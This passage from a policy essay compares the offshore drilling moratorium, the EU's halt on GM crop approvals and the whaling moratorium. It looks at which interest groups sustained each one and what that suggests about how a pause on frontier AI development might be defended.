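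Fishermen were less reliable allies. Commercial fishermen on Georges Bank feared for their catch, but anglers benefit from oil platforms because many fish thrive around them. In September 2026 President Trump used an executive order about recreational fishing to start a programme for leaving old platforms in the sea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Offshore oil rigs could be 'toppled' off California under Trump plan* (2026). Fully removing some of the largest platforms can cost more than $200 million, so the oil companies that own them may benefit most.

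### What four-dollar petrol did

Public support for the moratorium depended heavily on the price of fuel. The political scientist Eric Smith compared eleven Field Institute polls in *Support for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling among the California Public* (Smith, 2003) and found that Californians tended to favour more drilling when petrol was expensive. Later polls by the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) show the same pattern, but their wording differs, so the two series are only roughly comparable.

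| Year | Californians who favoured more drilling | Pollster | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 57% | Field | Energy crisis |
| 1998 | 20% | Field | Petrol at a historic low, after inflation |
| 2001 | 45% | Field | Rapid rise in petrol prices |
| 2008 | 51% | PPIC | Petrol at more than $4 a gallon |
| 2010 | 36% | PPIC | Deepwater Horizon oil spill |

Between 1998 and 2001, support for drilling rose by 38 percentage points among people with household incomes below $20,000, and by 18 to 24 points in every other income group. Smith concludes that self-interest was an important cause. Party mattered at least as much. Support rose from 13 to 21 per cent among strong Democrats and from 30 to 72 per cent among strong Republicans, after the two parties' leaders began to disagree about drilling. Both parties had accepted the restrictions when hardly anyone was thinking about them,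 but the issue became partisan as soon as the restrictions seemed to cost something.

The same thing happened nationally in 2008. Pew Research Center's *Gas Prices Pump Up Support for Drilling* (2008) found that half of Americans supported drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska, up from 42 per cent four months earlier. In California, PPIC's *Californians Back Offshore Drilling by Slim Margin* (2008) found that support for offshore drilling had risen ten points in a year. The Los Angeles Times' *Offshore drilling foes relent* reported that, on one day in June, Florida's governor, Charlie Crist, softened his opposition and John McCain, the Republican candidate for president, reversed his. Charter, by then at another environmental group, called 2008 the ban's riskiest year in 29.

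Everyone involved knew that new wells would take years to produce oil. McCain's adviser admitted that drilling would have no immediate effect on prices, but said it would send a signal to the markets. In July President George W. Bush lifted a separate presidential ban, and in September a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses left the moratorium out of its spending bill. The Senate passed the bill by 78 votes to 12, according to JURIST's *US Senate approves expiration of moratorium on offshore oil drilling* (2008). The moratorium ended at midnight on 30 September without a vote to repeal it.

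Yearly renewal made this much easier. If supporters have a 97 per cent chance of winning each vote, and the votes are independent, they have about a 45 per cent chance of winning 26 in a row. A pause that needed five such votes would have an 86 per cent chance of surviving them all. Because losing one vote would end the pause, its chances would be lower if it were holding back a popular new medicine, or anything else that voters could be told they were missing.

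Yet the federal government has granted no new drilling leases off California since the mid-1980s. Less than two years after the moratorium ended, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and PPIC (2010) found that 59 per cent of Californians opposed more drilling, up from 43 per cent a year before.

Charter and his allies had also used the quiet years to win protections that did not expire. Most coastal counties passed laws against the pipes, docks and storage tanks that offshore wells need on land. The oil industry challenged 18 of these laws in court and lost, according to Lookout Santa Cruz. In 1992 Charter's ally Leon Panetta, who chaired the House Budget Committee, added a ban on drilling in Monterey Bay to a hurricane relief bill. Congress separately closed much of the eastern Gulf until 2022, and President Trump later extended the protection off Florida to 2032.

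Governments sometimes also paid those who lost out from restrictions. In 2002 the Bush administration agreed to pay three oil companies $115 million to surrender leases off the Florida Panhandle. The president's brother Jeb, who was governor of Florida, had urged him to negotiate. Such a payment permanently removes an opponent who could otherwise return a year after a repeal bill is defeated. Buying out frontier AI companies would cost far more.

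The White House is seeking the first new leases in the Pacific in more than 40 years, and in 2025 Santa Cruz County hired Charter again. Oceana, an ocean conservation group, says it and its partners had gathered more than 300,000 comments against the leasing plan by January 2026. California's government also opposes the plan, citing a coastal economy worth $51 billion, according to Random Lengths News' *California's Coast Is Not for Sale* (2026). Few of the people who marched after the 1969 spill can still be active, but the counties, hotels and beaches remain.

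### Europe's halt on GM crops

The European Union (EU) stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) products in 1998, without any law imposing the halt. In June 1999 several governments announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM food. Environment ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg took the strictest position. *The so-called ‘moratorium’ on the licensing of new genetically modified (GM) products* (Lieberman and Gray, 2006) calls the episode "a study in ambiguity". A World Trade Organization panel later had to decide whether a moratorium had existed, and found that it had, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law.

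Environmental groups such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth led the campaign. Murphy and Levidow describe how public protests led large food retailers to remove GM ingredients from their own brands before politicians imposed the halt in an effort to regain control. A shop could drop GM soya from its biscuits at modest cost and advertise the fact. Retailers with frightened customers had a commercial reason to side with Greenpeace, whether or not they agreed with it about biotechnology.

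Organic farmers had more to lose. EU rules do not let them use GM seed or feed, and pollen from a neighbour's field can contaminate their crops. Suppose an organic farmer grows 500 tonnes of maize and earns €100 a tonne more than a conventional grower. If contamination means the crop can't be sold as organic, the farmer loses €50,000. Avoiding that loss is worth spending many evenings at meetings and paying for a subscription to an organic growers' association. The controversy also brought the organic sector new customers, and the trade publication Just Food says that opposition to GM products gave the industry "a major boost".

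The halt ended in May 2004, when the European Commission approved a pest-resistant sweetcorn called Bt-11 (Scott, *Euro GM moratorium ends*). New rules on labelling and traceability had taken effect a month earlier. The governments had stated their conditions for ending the halt, and regulation then replaced it. An AI pause with a similar condition, such as a working system of safety tests, could end the same way, and many of its supporters would think it should.

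But the opponents of GM crops remained active. In *Power Struggle over Biotech in Brussels* (December 2004), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory described an "unfinished battle" between companies and environmental groups over the new rules. Several countries still banned GM products that the EU had approved. In June 2005, a large majority of ministers rejected the Commission's attempt to make some of them lift their bans, according to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology. The political scientists Tiberghien and Papic trace part of the resistance to small countries and to a network of regions that had declared themselves GM-free. Upper Austria and Tuscany, which helped lead the network, both market their food by its local character.

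Ten years after the halt began, national governments were adding bans. France banned the cultivation of MON 810, an insect-resistant GM maize, in 2008, and Germany followed in 2009. In 2015 the EU gave its members a legal right to refuse cultivation of GM crops, and 17 countries and four regions used it. EU farmers now grow GM crops on about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

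Retailers proved the weakest of the three allies. In 2013 several large British supermarkets, including Tesco and Sainsbury's, dropped their promise to sell only chickens raised on non-GM feed, because suitable soya had become hard to obtain. Customers could not see the difference on the shelf, but the supermarkets kept avoiding GM ingredients in their own-brand food, where they would have appeared on the label.

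Europe had never stopped importing GM soya for animals. That exemption mostly kept livestock farmers, who would have been powerful opponents, from fighting the restrictions. A pause would give a similar exemption to businesses that rely on existing models.

The GM companies also became weaker in Europe as the restriction went on. Applications for field trials fell by 76 per cent in the four years after the freeze, according to Times Higher Education's *Putting GM trials back on the table*. Companies running fewer trials need fewer European researchers and suppliers, which leaves fewer people to complain to their local politicians. AI companies would also lose staff who train models during a pause, but they would probably keep most of their customers, so their political strength should decline more slowly.

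### Whaling: donors, governments and tourists

The whaling moratorium has lasted the longest of the three restrictions that stopped a commercial activity. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the intergovernmental body that manages whaling, voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Greenpeace had been sending small boats between whales and harpoons since 1975. Conservation groups had also encouraged countries without whaling fleets to join the commission, where each member has one vote.

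The commission can change a catch limit only with three-quarters of the votes. The moratorium passed by 25 to 7, with one vote to spare, and the same rule has protected it since. In 2018 Japan proposed a return to commercial whaling and lost by 41 to 27. The proposal needed 51 of those 68 votes, so 18 opponents could have blocked it. A treaty on AI could also require a large majority of its members to agree before anyone resumed training.

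The International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling does not bind countries that refuse to accept it. Norway formally objected to the moratorium and resumed commercial hunting in 1993. Iceland left the commission, came back with a reservation, and resumed in 2006. Japan dropped its objection in the 1980s after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, then killed hundreds of whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. It left the commission in 2019 and now hunts commercially in its own waters. The political scientist Jennifer Bailey argued in *Arrested Development* (2008) that the campaign against whaling failed to change norms because the whaling countries never accepted that whaling was wrong. Still, the three countries together catch far fewer whales than the industry did in the 1970s.

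Large membership organisations kept campaigning against whaling. Greenpeace, which has about three million donors worldwide, works on many other subjects, so it did not have to close when whaling got less news coverage. Whales also help it raise money. A photograph of a harpooned whale needs no explanation, and Japan's annual trips to the Antarctic gave campaigners new material for donors nearly every winter until 2019. A pause in AI development might not give campaigners similar material unless somebody broke it.

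Governments also kept defending restrictions, especially those with no affected industry to protect. Australia closed its last whaling station in 1978 and became one of the strictest opponents of whaling. In 2010 it took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme did not qualify as scientific research. A government department can follow a subject for decades at a cost that voters don't notice. For AI, the governments in this position would be those without a frontier company, although many of them hope to have one.

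Whale watching became a large industry only after the vote. The researcher Erich Hoyt estimated that about 400,000 people went whale watching in 1981 and spent about $14 million in total, so the industry was far too small to have won the vote a year later. *Whale Watching Worldwide*, a 2009 report for the International Fund for Animal Welfare, estimated 13 million people and $2.1 billion for 2008. The fund campaigns against whaling and had an incentive to publish a large number, but nobody doubts that the industry grew enormously.

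The moratorium did not create all that income, since tourists watch whales in Norway and Iceland as well. Icelandic operators have lobbied hard for a ban on hunting in Faxaflói, the bay outside Reykjavik where many of their boats work. They would like whaling to end altogether, but a local rule can protect most of their business, and data-centre neighbours are in much the same position.

### Did the restriction protect anyone's income?

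| Restriction | Who was still active ten years later | Whose income it protected | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Arms control specialists | Hardly anyone's | Still in force; underground tests went on for decades |
| Offshore drilling, 1982 | Coastal counties, state politicians, tourism businesses, environmental groups | Hotels, restaurants, some fishermen | Lapsed in 2008; no new federal leases off California since the 1980s |
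| GM crops, 1998 | Environmental groups, organic farmers, regional and national governments | Organic and "GM-free" producers | Ended in 2004; national bans followed |
| Commercial whaling, 1986 | Membership organisations, governments, some tourism businesses | Whale-watching companies, mostly later | Still in force; Norway, Iceland and Japan resumed hunting |

Businesses that already existed could help defend the restrictions that protected them. Hotels were on the Californian coast long before the moratorium, and organic farms existed before the GM dispute. Whale watching is the only one of these industries that grew from almost nothing while a restriction was in force, and it took more than a decade to become large. A pause that relied on new industries to defend it, such as data centre inspection, would have to survive its early and most dangerous years without their help.

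Not every lasting defender needed a financial stake. Greenpeace and the Australian government kept opposing whaling mainly because their supporters and voters wanted them to. The test ban's supporters had no large organisation with other reasons to exist and no elected officials whose district depended on the treaty, so little kept them on the issue when the Vietnam War came along. Four cases are too few to show whether money, organisation or local government mattered most, particularly as the drilling campaign had all three.

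These cases may also overstate how well financial stakes protect a restriction, because the opposing industries had alternatives. Weapons laboratories could test underground, oil companies could drill in the western Gulf of Mexico, seed companies could sell to farmers in the Americas, and Japan could leave the whaling commission. Each restriction therefore hurt its opponents less and was easier for its supporters to defend. Under a pause that covered every country with enough chips, AI companies would have nowhere to build better models.

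They would also have far more money at stake. Commercial whaling was already declining in 1982, and the $2.1 billion tourists spent on whale watching in 2008 is about half a per cent of Anthropic's February valuation. Offshore oil comes closest to AI in economic value, and a coalition of tourism businesses, state governments and coastal politicians from both parties kept restrictions on drilling in place for 26 years, until petrol reached four dollars a gallon.
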